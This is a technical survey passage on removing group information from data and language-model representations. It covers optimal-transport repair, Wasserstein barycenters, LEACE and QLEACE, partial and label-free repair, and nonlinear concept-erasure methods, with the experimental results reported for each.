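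### The Gaussian case

For normally distributed groups, the transport map has a closed form. Let the groups have means m₀ and m₁ and covariance matrices C₀ and C₁. The optimal map from group 0 to group 1 is

T(x) = m₁ + A(x − m₀), with A = C₀^(−1/2) (C₀^(1/2) C₁ C₀^(1/2))^(1/2) C₀^(−1/2).

The matrix A stretches and shears group 0 until it has the covariance of group 1. The squared Wasserstein distance adds a cost for the means to a cost for the spreads:

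W² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + trace[C₀ + C₁ − 2(C₀^(1/2) C₁ C₀^(1/2))^(1/2)].

The barycenter is also normal. Its mean is the weighted average of the group means, and its covariance C solves

C = π₀(C^(1/2) C₀ C^(1/2))^(1/2) + π₁(C^(1/2) C₁ C^(1/2))^(1/2).

*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) uses equivalent formulas for any family of distributions that differ only by suitable affine maps. If the coordinates are independent in every group, the equation averages the standard deviations.

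In the two-group example, the means (−1, 0) and (1, 0) average to (0, 0), and the standard deviations (1, 1) and (1, 3) average to (1, 2). Repair moves a point (x₁, x₂) in group 0 to (x₁ + 1, 2x₂) and a point in group 1 to (x₁ − 1, ⅔x₂). The mean squared change in each group is 2, of which 1 comes from shifting the mean and 1 from changing the spread.

| Edit | Needs each input's label | Mean squared change | Best balanced accuracy of any reader |
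|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE or direction ablation | No | 2 | 74% |
| Shifting the means only (Oracle LEACE) | Yes | 1 | 74% |
| Total repair to the barycenter | Yes | 2 | 50% |

Total repair and LEACE change the data by the same amount here, but only by coincidence. Total repair keeps the variation of the first coordinate within each group, which LEACE deletes, but it changes the data just as much by equalizing the spread of the second coordinate across groups.

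Xu and Strohmer use affine maps like these because they take little compute, even for high-dimensional data. If the groups are not normally distributed, such maps equalize their means and covariances but may leave other differences. Suppose one group takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, and another is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their means and variances already match, so the affine map does not change them, and a reader can still tell them apart perfectly.

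### The cost in accuracy

Any common target would hide the group, including a single point. Del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycenter by bounding how much accuracy the repair can cost on a task with two outcomes. Let η_s(x) be the probability of a positive outcome for someone in group s with data x. Assume that this probability changes by at most K per unit of distance. The theorem states that the best classifier's error rises by at most

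2√2 K [π₀W²(group 0, target) + π₁W²(group 1, target)]^(1/2).

The proof applies the best original classifier to the repaired data. Suppose the probability of a positive outcome is 0.7 at x. Predicting "positive" is wrong 30% of the time and predicting "negative" is wrong 70% of the time, so changing the prediction adds 0.4 to the error. The prediction changes only if the repair moves x to a point where the probability is on the other side of 0.5, which means the probability changes by at least 0.2. The added error is therefore at most twice the change in probability. Since the probability changes by at most K per unit of distance, the added error is at most 2K times the distance moved. Averaging over everyone gives a bound in terms of the root mean squared distance. The barycenter minimizes this distance among all common targets, so it gives the smallest bound.

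The theorem needs another condition. Its bound holds if the outcome depends on x in the same way in both groups, but it can fail otherwise. The original classifier may use the group label, and the proof assumes it still can after the repair, but a classifier given only the repaired data can't. Suppose the outcome equals the group and the data are unrelated to both. The repair then changes nothing, so the bound on the increase in error is zero, but losing the label raises the error from 0 to 50% if the groups are equally large.

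Even then, the bound is loose. In the two-group example, the root mean squared distance is √2. If K is 0.1, the bound allows the error to rise by 40 percentage points, which is almost no assurance. Del Barrio and colleagues treat the bound as guidance for choosing the target.

The case for the barycenter is stronger when the task is to predict a number with the smallest squared error. According to *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025), the best predictor under parity makes the best unconstrained predictions and then moves each group's predictions to their barycenter. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that the added error is exactly the weighted average squared Wasserstein distance from the groups' unconstrained predictions to the barycenter, which measures the unconstrained predictor's unfairness. If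 the invented test scores were such predictions, parity would add 6,250 to the mean squared error, equivalent to a typical shift of 79 points. This result concerns predictions for one task, so it does not prove that the barycenter is the best target for representations with many uses.

### Experiments on repaired tables

Del Barrio and colleagues tested their repair on the Adult Income data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 27,325 people, using five numerical attributes such as age and education. They then repaired the attributes of another 2,500 people with respect to gender and applied the same classifiers. The ratio in the table is the share of women predicted to have a high income divided by the same share for men.

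| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each column separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Joint, averaging destinations | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, splitting points | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Splitting was guaranteed to produce a ratio of 1 for both classifiers, because the repaired data for women and men consist of the same points with the same weights, so every classifier must treat the two groups alike. The informative result is the drop in accuracy, which was 0.1 percentage points for logistic regression and 3.7 for the random forest. Some of the forest's drop may come from training it on unrepaired data and then applying it to repaired data.

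Later experiments compare barycenter solvers, the algorithms that compute the target and move the data there. Some solvers work directly on lists of points. Neural solvers train networks to move the data, which makes them easier to apply to large datasets and new inputs. Montesuma repaired four datasets with 13 solvers and fitted a logistic regression to each repaired version. The table lists selection ratios for some of the solvers on three datasets: Adult (by gender), COMPAS (criminal records, by race) and a US youth survey (by gender and race combined).

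| Solver | Adult | COMPAS | Youth survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Discrete (lists of points) | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Gradient flow (lists of points) | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Normalizing flow (neural) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| U-NOT (neural) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| NWBU (neural) | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| BaryFM (neural, Montesuma's method) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The solvers that work on lists of points came close to parity, while several neural solvers left much of the gap, and NWBU widened it on two of the three datasets. On Adult, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.8% with the discrete solver but only to 80.5% with the normalizing flow, which may have preserved accuracy by moving the groups too little. BaryFM did well on average, but its Adult ratio had a standard deviation of 0.17, so individual runs could still be far from parity. The youth survey has four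 groups, and its score averages three ratios, so the score can be near 1 even when some ratios are well above 1 and others well below.

Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, had found a similar pattern. On Adult, their ratio for gender was 1.96 without repair, 1.46 with the normalizing flow and 1.01 with a gradient flow that repaired only the input features. These ratios appear to be inverted, since 1/1.96 is the familiar 0.51. When they predicted crime rates, the gradient flow removed the gap of 0.21 between racial groups' average predictions but raised the mean squared error from 0.018 to 0.037. The normalizing flow left both almost unchanged.

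A ratio near 1 shows only that one classifier, trained for one task, selects the groups at similar rates, which is much weaker than the guarantee. In the four-point example, a rule that selects everyone with a positive first coordinate has a ratio of exactly 1 before any repair, although the two coordinates together reveal the group. A direct test would train strong classifiers to predict the group from the repaired data, as in the audit proposed by Feldman and colleagues.

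### The conditions of the guarantee

The 50% ceiling holds only if the maps are exact. As the averaging example showed, a procedure that only approximates the right map can make the groups easier to identify than they were before the repair. Maps estimated from a sample are never quite exact. Moving the groups only part of the way to the target can also leave them fully distinguishable.

Each group has its own map, so the repair also requires the group label of every input, which can be a legal obstacle. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, write that US credit law rules out methods that explicitly consider protected status in training or prediction, including Feldman's and del Barrio's repairs. Xu and Strohmer add that attaching the label to each new record creates a risk of leaking it.

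When a language model receives a request, a label such as "harmful" is usually unknown, so a classifier would have to guess it before the repair. If the guesses are wrong for a random 10% of each group, the total variation distance between the groups after an otherwise exact repair is at most 0.1, so no classifier can predict the true label from the repaired data with balanced accuracy above 55%. Mistakes that depend on the content of the request can leave more information about the label.

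The guarantee holds only for the population the maps were fitted to. Suppose the mean of group 1 in the two-group example moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) in new data. The old maps leave the group means one unit apart, and a reader can identify the group with a balanced accuracy of 69%. Even within the original population, the guarantee covers only the groups as a whole, not subgroups such as nurses.

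Finally, the recipient must not have other data that restore the difference. In the four-point example, neither coordinate reveals the group by itself, so two organizations could each release one of them safely. But anyone who can match the two releases by person can identify every member of both groups. A recipient who knows the group labels and the repair maps can often fully reverse the repair, turning a repaired score of 625 back into 500 for a man or 750 for a woman. Xu and Strohmer describe a company that sends repaired predictions to a second company, which combines them with its own data. If those data include the sensitive attribute, the repair no longer protects anyone. In a neural network, an unedited representation that reaches later layers by another path also restores the difference.

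## When does the distributional guarantee weaken or fail?

After total repair, no classifier can predict group membership better than chance, because all groups have exactly the same distribution. In practice, a developer may move the groups only part of the way toward that distribution to preserve accuracy. Even a developer who wants total repair must fit the maps to a sample, and may not know which group a new input belongs to.

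### Moving the groups part of the way

Feldman and colleagues proposed a partial version of their method, called geometric repair. It moves each point a fraction t of the way along a straight line to its fully repaired position, so t = 0 changes nothing and t = 1 is total repair. Del Barrio and colleagues show that even t = 0.8 may remove none of the group information.

Their example is the pair of intervals from the discussion of distances, where one group covers K to K + 1 evenly and the other covers −K − 1 to −K. The left ends of the intervals are 2K + 1 apart. The barycenter is the interval from −½ to ½, and moving both groups a fraction t of the way there shrinks the offset to (1 − t)(2K + 1). Two intervals of length one overlap only if their offset is less than 1, so the total variation distance after the repair is

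min(1, (1 − t)(2K + 1)).

The table shows the result for K = 2, next to an alternative called random repair.

| Amount of repair t | Wasserstein distance, geometric repair | Best balanced accuracy, geometric repair | Best balanced accuracy, random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 75% | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

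At t = 0.8, the Wasserstein distance has fallen by 80%, but a reader can still identify every point's group. The farther apart the groups start, the later the reader begins to make mistakes. With K = 10, this happens only after the groups have moved more than 95% of the way.

The reason is that total variation distance equals the share of pairs that differ when each member of one group is paired with a member of the other so that as many pairs as possible are identical. Geometric repair brings the two members of a pair closer together, but they don't coincide until t = 1.

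Random repair, which del Barrio and colleagues propose instead, makes some of the pairs coincide at once. It moves each point all the way to its repaired position with probability t and otherwise leaves it where it was. Each group's distribution is then a mixture of the common target, with weight t, and the group's original distribution, with weight 1 − t. The common part cancels when the groups are compared, so the distance between them is 1 − t times the original distance. At t = 0.9 it is at most 0.1, so no reader can exceed 55% accuracy.

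This ceiling is an average over the population. In the interval example, the 10% of points that random repair leaves unchanged still lie where no member of the other group can be, so anyone who sees them can tell their group with certainty. Random repair also changes the data more than geometric repair does. Its mean squared change is t times that of total repair, while geometric repair's is t² times, which at t = 0.9 gives 90% for random repair and 81% for geometric repair. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* reports that US lenders are not allowed to add randomness to their input data, so they can't use random repair.

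Del Barrio and colleagues compared random and geometric repair on the Adult Income data by finding the amount of repair, t, at which the confidence interval for the selection ratio between women and men reached 0.8. For logistic regression, this took t = 0.3 with random repair and 0.55 with geometric repair, with error rates of 20.7% and 21.4%. For the random forest, it took 0.5 with either method, with error rates of 19.3% and 20.8%, and geometric repair gave the better ratio at higher values of t. Both were income classifiers trained before the repair, so these results don't show how well a classifier trained to infer gender could do so from the repaired data.

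### What a small transport distance does limit

A small Wasserstein distance therefore does not limit how well an unrestricted adversary can tell the groups apart. For single scores, *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* proves that the distance equals the gap in selection rates added up over all thresholds. When the total is small, most thresholds select the groups at similar rates, but the gap can still be large at a few thresholds, and an adversary can use any one of them.

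More data or more averaging doesn't always close this gap. As the number of coin tosses grows, the standardized number of heads gets closer to a normal distribution in Wasserstein distance, but its total variation distance from the normal distribution stays at 1. This is because the standardized number of heads can take only finitely many values, and a normal variable has zero probability of equaling any of them. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) mentions discrete sums as a case where convergence in total variation can fail.

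A small Wasserstein distance does limit readers whose output changes slowly. Suppose a reader guesses group 1 with probability f(x), and f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Such a function is called Lipschitz with constant L. For any pair of points a and b, the two probabilities differ by at most L times the distance between a and b. Averaging over the pairing that requires the least movement shows that the groups' average probabilities differ by at most L·W, where W is the Wasserstein distance. The reader's balanced accuracy is then at most

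½(1 + L·W).

The fairness literature traces bounds of this kind to a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. In the interval example with K = 2 and t = 0.8, W is 1. A reader with L = 0.2 can reach at most 60% accuracy, while a simple threshold is always correct.

The bound is useful only if something keeps L small. Multiplying all the data by 10 multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 10 but leaves total variation unchanged, so whether a distance is small or a reader changes slowly depends on the scale of the data. A network layer with large weights magnifies small differences in the same way. A developer could in principle bound L for the later layers of a fixed model, but an outsider who trains a new classifier has no reason to limit L.

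Adding noise imposes the limit on everyone. Two bell curves with standard deviation σ, centered a distance r apart, have a total variation distance of at most 0.4r/σ. If independent Gaussian noise blurs every point, averaging this over the best pairing gives

total variation after noise ≤ 0.4W/σ.

*Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) proves a version, taken from Chae and Walker, for other kinds of noise. At K = 2 and t = 0.8, noise with σ = 1 reduces the best possible reader's accuracy from 100% to at most 70%. But the standard deviation within each group is only 0.29, so noise that strong also hides most of the differences between members of the same group.

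### Maps fitted to a sample

A developer who aims for total repair has only estimates of the groups' true distributions. If the maps align these estimates exactly, and the estimates for groups 0 and 1 are within ε₀ and ε₁ of the truth in total variation, then the repaired groups are at most ε₀ + ε₁ apart in total variation. This follows from the data processing inequality, because applying a map cannot increase the error in an estimate. Drift after fitting adds to the distance in the same way. If each group's distribution later moves by 0.05 in total variation, the best reader can gain up to five percentage points of accuracy.

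In total variation, a raw sample of n points is at the maximum distance, 1, from the continuous distribution it was drawn from, however large n is. This is because the event "the value is one of these n points" has probability 1 under the sample and 0 under the distribution. No estimator, however elaborate, converges in total variation for every distribution, according to a theorem cited in *Limit Distribution for Smooth Total Variation and χ²-Divergence in High Dimensions* (2020).

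A perfect result on the fitting sample is no evidence about new data. If the two groups' samples are the same size, the optimal plan matches their members one to one, and the repair moves both members of each pair to their midpoint. The repaired samples then coincide exactly, whatever the groups looked like before. If the sizes differ, splitting each point among its destinations also makes the samples coincide, while averaging the destinations generally leaves them different. Neither procedure reduces the error in estimating the population from the samples.

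Noise helps here too, because blurring the sample and the population brings them closer together. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) proves that after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average total variation distance between the two is at most

(1/√2 + s/σ)^(d/2) · e^(3d/16) / √n,

where d is the number of coordinates and s measures how widely the data spread. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but it grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Suppose the noise is as large as the spread, so s = σ, and the developer wants to hold the best reader to 55% on average. The bound then asks for about 1,000 examples per group with one coordinate, 3.6 million with ten and 32 billion with twenty.

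These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so a smaller sample may be enough, especially if the data vary in only a few directions. But a BERT representation has 768 coordinates, and the bound gives no useful guarantee for data with that many. Linear erasure needs far fewer examples, because the number required grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

### Repairing new points

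A plan fitted to a sample also doesn't specify where to move a point outside the sample. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) point out in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* that solving the whole transport problem again for each new batch is slow, because the time grows with the cube of the number of points. They instead extend the fitted map in two steps.

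1. Divide the space into cells, one for each point in the fitting sample, and send everything in a cell to that point's repaired value.
2. Smooth the jumps between cells so that the map becomes continuous, while still sending the original points to their repaired values.

The construction preserves cyclical monotonicity, the multidimensional counterpart of preserving rank. De-Diego and colleagues consider the first step sufficient for large samples, which may be true for their purpose of giving two groups similar chances of credit. But the first step can fail completely against an unrestricted reader, because it gives each new member a value from their own group's list of repaired values. If the two lists share no values, as can happen when the repair averages destinations, a reader who knows the lists can identify the group of every new point.

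Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, consider a large archive of unlabeled records and a small labeled sample. They compute the transport plan on interpolated values to cover those missing from the sample, and assume that the sample and the archive come from the same unchanging population. In their example, an employer has records for all job applicants, but only a few gave their religion and gender in a voluntary survey. These volunteers may differ from the other applicants. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, warn that response rates to such questionnaires could vary significantly between groups. Maps fitted to the volunteers would then be wrong for the archive from the start.

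Langbridge and colleagues also aim for less than full independence. They repair the data separately at each level of education, so that the groups have the same distribution within each level. They don't repair differences in education itself, which they regard as a problem in society rather than in the model. A classifier can still use these differences to predict a person's group. If 40% of one group and 25% of the other went to college, the total variation distance between the groups in the repaired data can be as high as 0.15, which allows a balanced accuracy of up to 57.5%.

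### Matching only means and covariances

Whole distributions are hard to estimate, so a developer may match only a few of their properties. The Gaussian transport map equalizes the groups' means and covariances, which achieves total repair if the groups are normally distributed. If they also share a covariance matrix, LEACE alone is enough for distributional erasure, because it equalizes the means and changes both covariances in the same way.

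In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove a more limited guarantee for other distributions. A moment of order n is the average of a product of n coordinates, with repeats allowed. The moments of order 1 are the means, and the moments of orders 1 and 2 determine the covariances. A polynomial predictor of degree N computes its output from products of up to N coordinates. If all groups have the same moments up to order N, no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. The converse also holds for common losses such as cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. If no polynomial predictor of degree N does better than the best constant guess under such a loss, all groups have the same moments up to order N.

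The result follows from the theorem about linear guardedness. A quadratic predictor of x₁ and x₂ is a linear predictor of the list x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂². If the groups have equal moments up to order 2, this list has the same average in every group, so it linearly guards the concept. The same argument works for higher degrees with longer lists.

Quirke and Belrose call the case N = 2 quadratic LEACE, or QLEACE. It uses the Gaussian transport map to give each group the mean and covariance of the Gaussian barycenter. They prove that this is the smallest edit, in mean squared change, that equalizes means and covariances. The proof requires full-rank covariance matrices but not normally distributed data. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond quadratic classifiers.

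In the earlier example, one group takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the other is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their moments agree up to order 3, so QLEACE does not change them. The average of x⁴ is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, a difference that a predictor of degree 4 can exploit. As with linear erasure, the guarantee does not cover accuracy. The rule "guess the first group if x² is at least 1" uses only a quadratic function, yet it correctly classifies all of the first group and 68% of the second, a balanced accuracy of 84%.

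Matching higher-order moments soon becomes impractical. A BERT representation has 768 means, about 295,000 distinct second-order moments, about 76 million third-order moments, and about 14.6 billion fourth-order moments.

### Training networks on erased data

Quirke and Belrose also tested how well neural networks learn from data after such edits. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn simple statistics such as means and covariances first and more complicated patterns later. If so, removing the simple statistics should make learning harder. They took three sets of labeled images (CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and photographs of house numbers), treated the image's class as the concept, and edited the images in four ways:

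- LEACE, which equalizes the class means.
- QLEACE, which equalizes means and covariances but applies a different map to each class.
- ALF-QLEACE, which applies LEACE and then deletes the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. It treats all images alike, but leaves some quadratic information.
- A gradient-based method that adjusts the images themselves until their means and covariances nearly match, with a penalty for moving too far from the originals. It can't be applied to new images.

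They then trained networks from scratch, from simple feedforward networks to ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2, two modern image models. They measured difficulty as the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size, so a higher score means the class was harder to learn. The table gives the scores for a version of CIFAR-10 in which they first scaled every pixel to mean zero and variance one.

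| Network | No edit | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Across the experiments, LEACE raised both the difficulty score and the final loss for all networks and datasets, although the increase in difficulty for ConvNeXt here is within the variation between runs. Its effect varied little with network size, and widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not help them overcome it. The networks still learned, as expected, because equalizing the class means leaves nonlinear differences between classes in place.

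QLEACE usually slowed feedforward networks more than LEACE did. The modern image models also learned more slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than that of the same models trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. For Swin, the slow start still outweighed the late gain in the overall score. ConvNeXt's score was a third of its score on unedited data. Backfiring also occurred in simple networks, including all the feedforward networks with two or three layers on CIFARNet.

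QLEACE, like Oracle LEACE, uses the label at the time of the edit. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the unedited images all lie in the same box. QLEACE stretches and shears this box differently for each class, and a network can learn to recognize the resulting shapes. The models therefore reached a lower loss by learning to detect the edit, not by getting better at recognizing ships or horses.

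A small example shows how much information such an edit can add. Suppose a number equals −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in group A and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in group B. Both means are zero, and the best classifier can predict the group with 65% balanced accuracy. The standard deviations are 0.71 and 0.89, and QLEACE changes both to 0.80 by moving A's nonzero values out to ±1.13 and B's in to ±0.90. Each nonzero value now occurs in only one group, so the best balanced accuracy rises to 90%, even though no quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss.

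Neither of the two alternatives backfired, but neither was clearly better than LEACE. The gradient-based method made learning harder for every architecture, though it was less effective than QLEACE in feedforward networks. In most experiments, ALF-QLEACE slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though its first step is LEACE. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting high-variance directions had made the images easier to learn from, as normalizing data does. The results were ambiguous when they scaled the pixels beforehand, as in the table. They advise caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE the reliable choice for making a feature harder to learn.

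### Choosing a map without the label

When new inputs lack group labels, a developer can't apply a separate map to each group, but could instead use a single map for everyone. Zhou and Mareček construct such a map without knowing any individual's group. They need the distribution of the attributes in each group, such as from a census, and they assume that the data to be repaired are an unbiased sample of the same population.

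A single map can work well if the groups are far apart. In the interval example with K = 2, keeping only the fractional part of each number gives both groups the same uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and preserves everyone's position within their own interval. If the groups overlap, a single map has to discard more information. Suppose a number equals 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in group A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in group B. Group A has 0.3 more probability at 0, and group B has 0.3 more at 2. The groups can match after the edit only if these two surpluses produce the same outputs, so the map must treat 0 and 2 alike. The output can then show only whether the number was 1. Separate maps for the two groups can give them the same distribution while keeping low values below high ones within each group.

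The other option is to predict the group with a classifier and apply that group's map. The classifier uses only the representation, so the procedure is still a single map and the same limit applies. Suppose two groups are normal with standard deviation 1, and the classifier assigns each number to the group with the nearer mean. The repair then shifts each number toward the midpoint of the two means by half the distance between them.

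| Distance between the means | Best balanced accuracy before repair | After repair with guessed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% |
| 4 | 98% | 52% |

With true labels, every entry in the last column would be 50%. The repair works well for groups that were easy to tell apart and does little for those that overlap. In the middle row the classifier misjudges 16% of each group, all of them members on the other group's side of the midpoint. The repair shifts these members the opposite way from the rest of their group, so the groups don't line up afterward and a reader can still partly tell them apart. If the same number of mistakes were random, no reader could exceed 58%. Saillenfest proves that misclassified points rule out exact alignment for MUtE, a nonlinear method that also chooses its maps using a classifier's guesses.

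A better classifier can't remove the residue, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where the groups overlap. If a language model had to classify each request as harmful or harmless before repairing its representation, it would make most of its mistakes on borderline requests, and the repair would leave some information about harmfulness in their representations.

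## How well do nonlinear erasure methods withstand new classifiers?

Total repair needs the group label of every input, and guessing the label leaves some group information behind where the groups overlap. Researchers who edit language-model representations therefore fit a map that takes only the representation as input. They aim for distributional erasure, but they judge success by training new classifiers on the edited vectors. This test can prove that information about the concept remains, but not that it is gone, because a classifier that fails may be too weak to find it.

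### Measuring dependence with kernels

Linear erasure compares the groups' averages of each coordinate, while kernel methods compare their averages of a very large family of smooth functions of the representation. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between the groups' averages over all functions in the family up to a fixed size. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) sums squared covariances between such functions and the label. For two groups, HSIC is the squared MMD times a constant that depends on the group sizes.

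With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, both measures are zero only if the groups have identical distributions. An edit that made either measure exactly zero over the whole population would therefore achieve distributional erasure.

A small HSIC value guarantees much less. Simai and colleagues prove that shrinking a variable toward zero shrinks its HSIC with any other variable toward zero, although shrinking is reversible and so loses no information. Methods based on HSIC therefore rescale the vectors before measuring, but HSIC can still be small when groups differ only in fine detail. Suppose group A takes the values 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, and group B takes 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. Every function that changes slowly has almost the same average in both groups, but whether the last digit is even or odd identifies the group of every value.

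### Obliviator, LEOPARD and KRaM

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use HSIC as a training penalty. Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network whose output has low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original representation (and with the task label, if available).
2. Among smooth functions of that output with zero covariance with the concept, keep those most strongly related to the original representation and the task. They become the input to the next round.

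In the Obliviator experiments, researchers erased gender from biographies and race from tweets, using dialect as a proxy for race. The remaining information was used to predict profession from the biographies, and sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user from the tweets. The representations came from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. After each round of erasure, the researchers tried to predict the erased attribute with three neural networks and seven settings of a support vector machine (SVM) that can draw very flexible boundaries, and reported the highest accuracy. On BERT's original representations, Obliviator reduced this accuracy to nearly that of always guessing the majority class on all three tasks, while the best earlier method stayed 8 to 12 points above that baseline.

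One of their trials shows why they used several kinds of classifier. When they replaced the repeated rounds with a single deeper network, the neural classifiers scored at chance, but an SVM was right about 80% of the time. They then compressed the same representations with the second step above, and new neural classifiers did about as well as the SVM. The information had survived the edit, but in a form that was hard for the first neural classifiers to learn.

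LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), minimizes the MMD between groups using only an orthogonal projection. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, which sets the balance between erasure and preserved information. In the four-point example, where the product of the coordinates gives the group, LEACE changes nothing because the means already match. Projecting onto the first coordinate leaves both groups at 1 and −1 equally often, which erases the group completely. Real groups, however, may not coincide in any large subspace. Minimizing MMD approximately also doesn't guarantee equal means, so a second version of LEOPARD applies linear erasure first. When Simai and colleagues compared methods on BERT representations of biographies, LEOPARD was among those that either leaked considerably more gender information than their own method or lost more accuracy in predicting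 professions.

KRaM, from 2023, trains a network to spread out the representations of inputs that share a concept label, so that they no longer cluster by label. This can also remove much other information. In a comparison by Saillenfest, the accuracy of a profession classifier using BERT representations of biographies fell from 80.0% to 51.2% after KRaM. KRaM also lowered the rank correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgments of word similarity from 0.70 to 0.33.

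### MUtE and MANCE

Saillenfest's own method, MUtE, gives every group the same bell-shaped distribution. Each round rotates the space and then reshapes each coordinate, separately for each group, to follow a standard normal distribution. The rotation mixes the coordinates, so the next round can correct relationships between them that the previous one missed. The groups' distributions would be guaranteed to match if the method ran for unlimited rounds and a perfect classifier chose each point's group.

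MUtE kept profession accuracy at 70.2% on the biographies. On tweets, it lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 71.0%, while KRaM did slightly better at 73.1%. Saillenfest also erased gender from word vectors and religion from GPT-4 embeddings of online comments. In all these tests, neural-network classifiers predicted the erased concept about as accurately as always guessing the majority class, but Saillenfest tried no other kind of classifier on it.

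*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that natural representations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. An edit that moves a representation off this surface may damage other concepts. MANCE trains a classifier for the concept and finds the direction each vector would have to move to change the prediction. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural representations vary, and moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbors. It does this 60 times, retraining the classifier every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

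The tests covered 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a response is safe. They also measured the damage to a property related to each concept, such as profession for gender and helpfulness for safety. With damage limited to three points, MANCE++ reduced a new neural classifier's accuracy to within half a point of always guessing the majority class in 32 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. Obliviator did so in 13. Without the manifold, a procedure otherwise similar to MANCE++ succeeded in 11.

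The concepts differed in how much nonlinear information remained. LEACE alone was enough for sycophancy. For safety, classifiers still beat the majority guess by 11.5 points after LEACE and the covariance step, and the full method reduced this to 0.2. Gender was the hardest to remove without harming the related property. MANCE++ reduced classifiers to chance on 3 of 13 models when that harm was limited to one point, and on 12 when the limit was five.

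These results probably overstate how well the method works. Each classifier was a small network trained on 7,200 examples for at most 200 steps. From each sequence of edits, Avitan and colleagues reported the edit with leakage closest to zero on the test data, so some of the success may be luck. They describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not guarantees.

### The conditional autoencoder

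The method of Simai and colleagues comes with a theorem about what an ideal result would preserve. It trains two networks together:

1. An encoder turns the representation x into a code z of 512 numbers.
2. A decoder receives z and the concept label c, and tries to reconstruct x.
3. Training minimizes the mean squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between z and c.

The decoder already has the concept label, so storing it in z does not help the decoder and is penalized. After training, z is the erased representation, and computing it for a new input does not require the label.

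The theorem assumes that X = f(U, C), where C is the concept, U is all the other content, and f never gives the same output for two different inputs. It also assumes that U is independent of C. Write H(X | C) for the average uncertainty about X, in bits, once C is known, and I(X; Z) for the number of bits that Z carries about X. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and Z is independent of C, then

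I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U),

and no other code that is computed from X and independent of C carries more.

Because the code Z depends only on X and is independent of the concept C, I(X; Z) equals I(X; Z | C), which is H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C). The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains when both Z and C are known. It can't be negative, and it is zero when X can be perfectly reconstructed from Z and C, so no code independent of C can contain more information about X than one that allows perfect reconstruction.

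This theorem describes an optimum but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. Its assumptions are also hard to satisfy. If f maps every input to a different output, the original representation always reveals the concept, so the groups can't overlap. The independence assumption fails whenever other content is associated with the concept, as profession is with gender. Preserving all of U would then preserve information about C.

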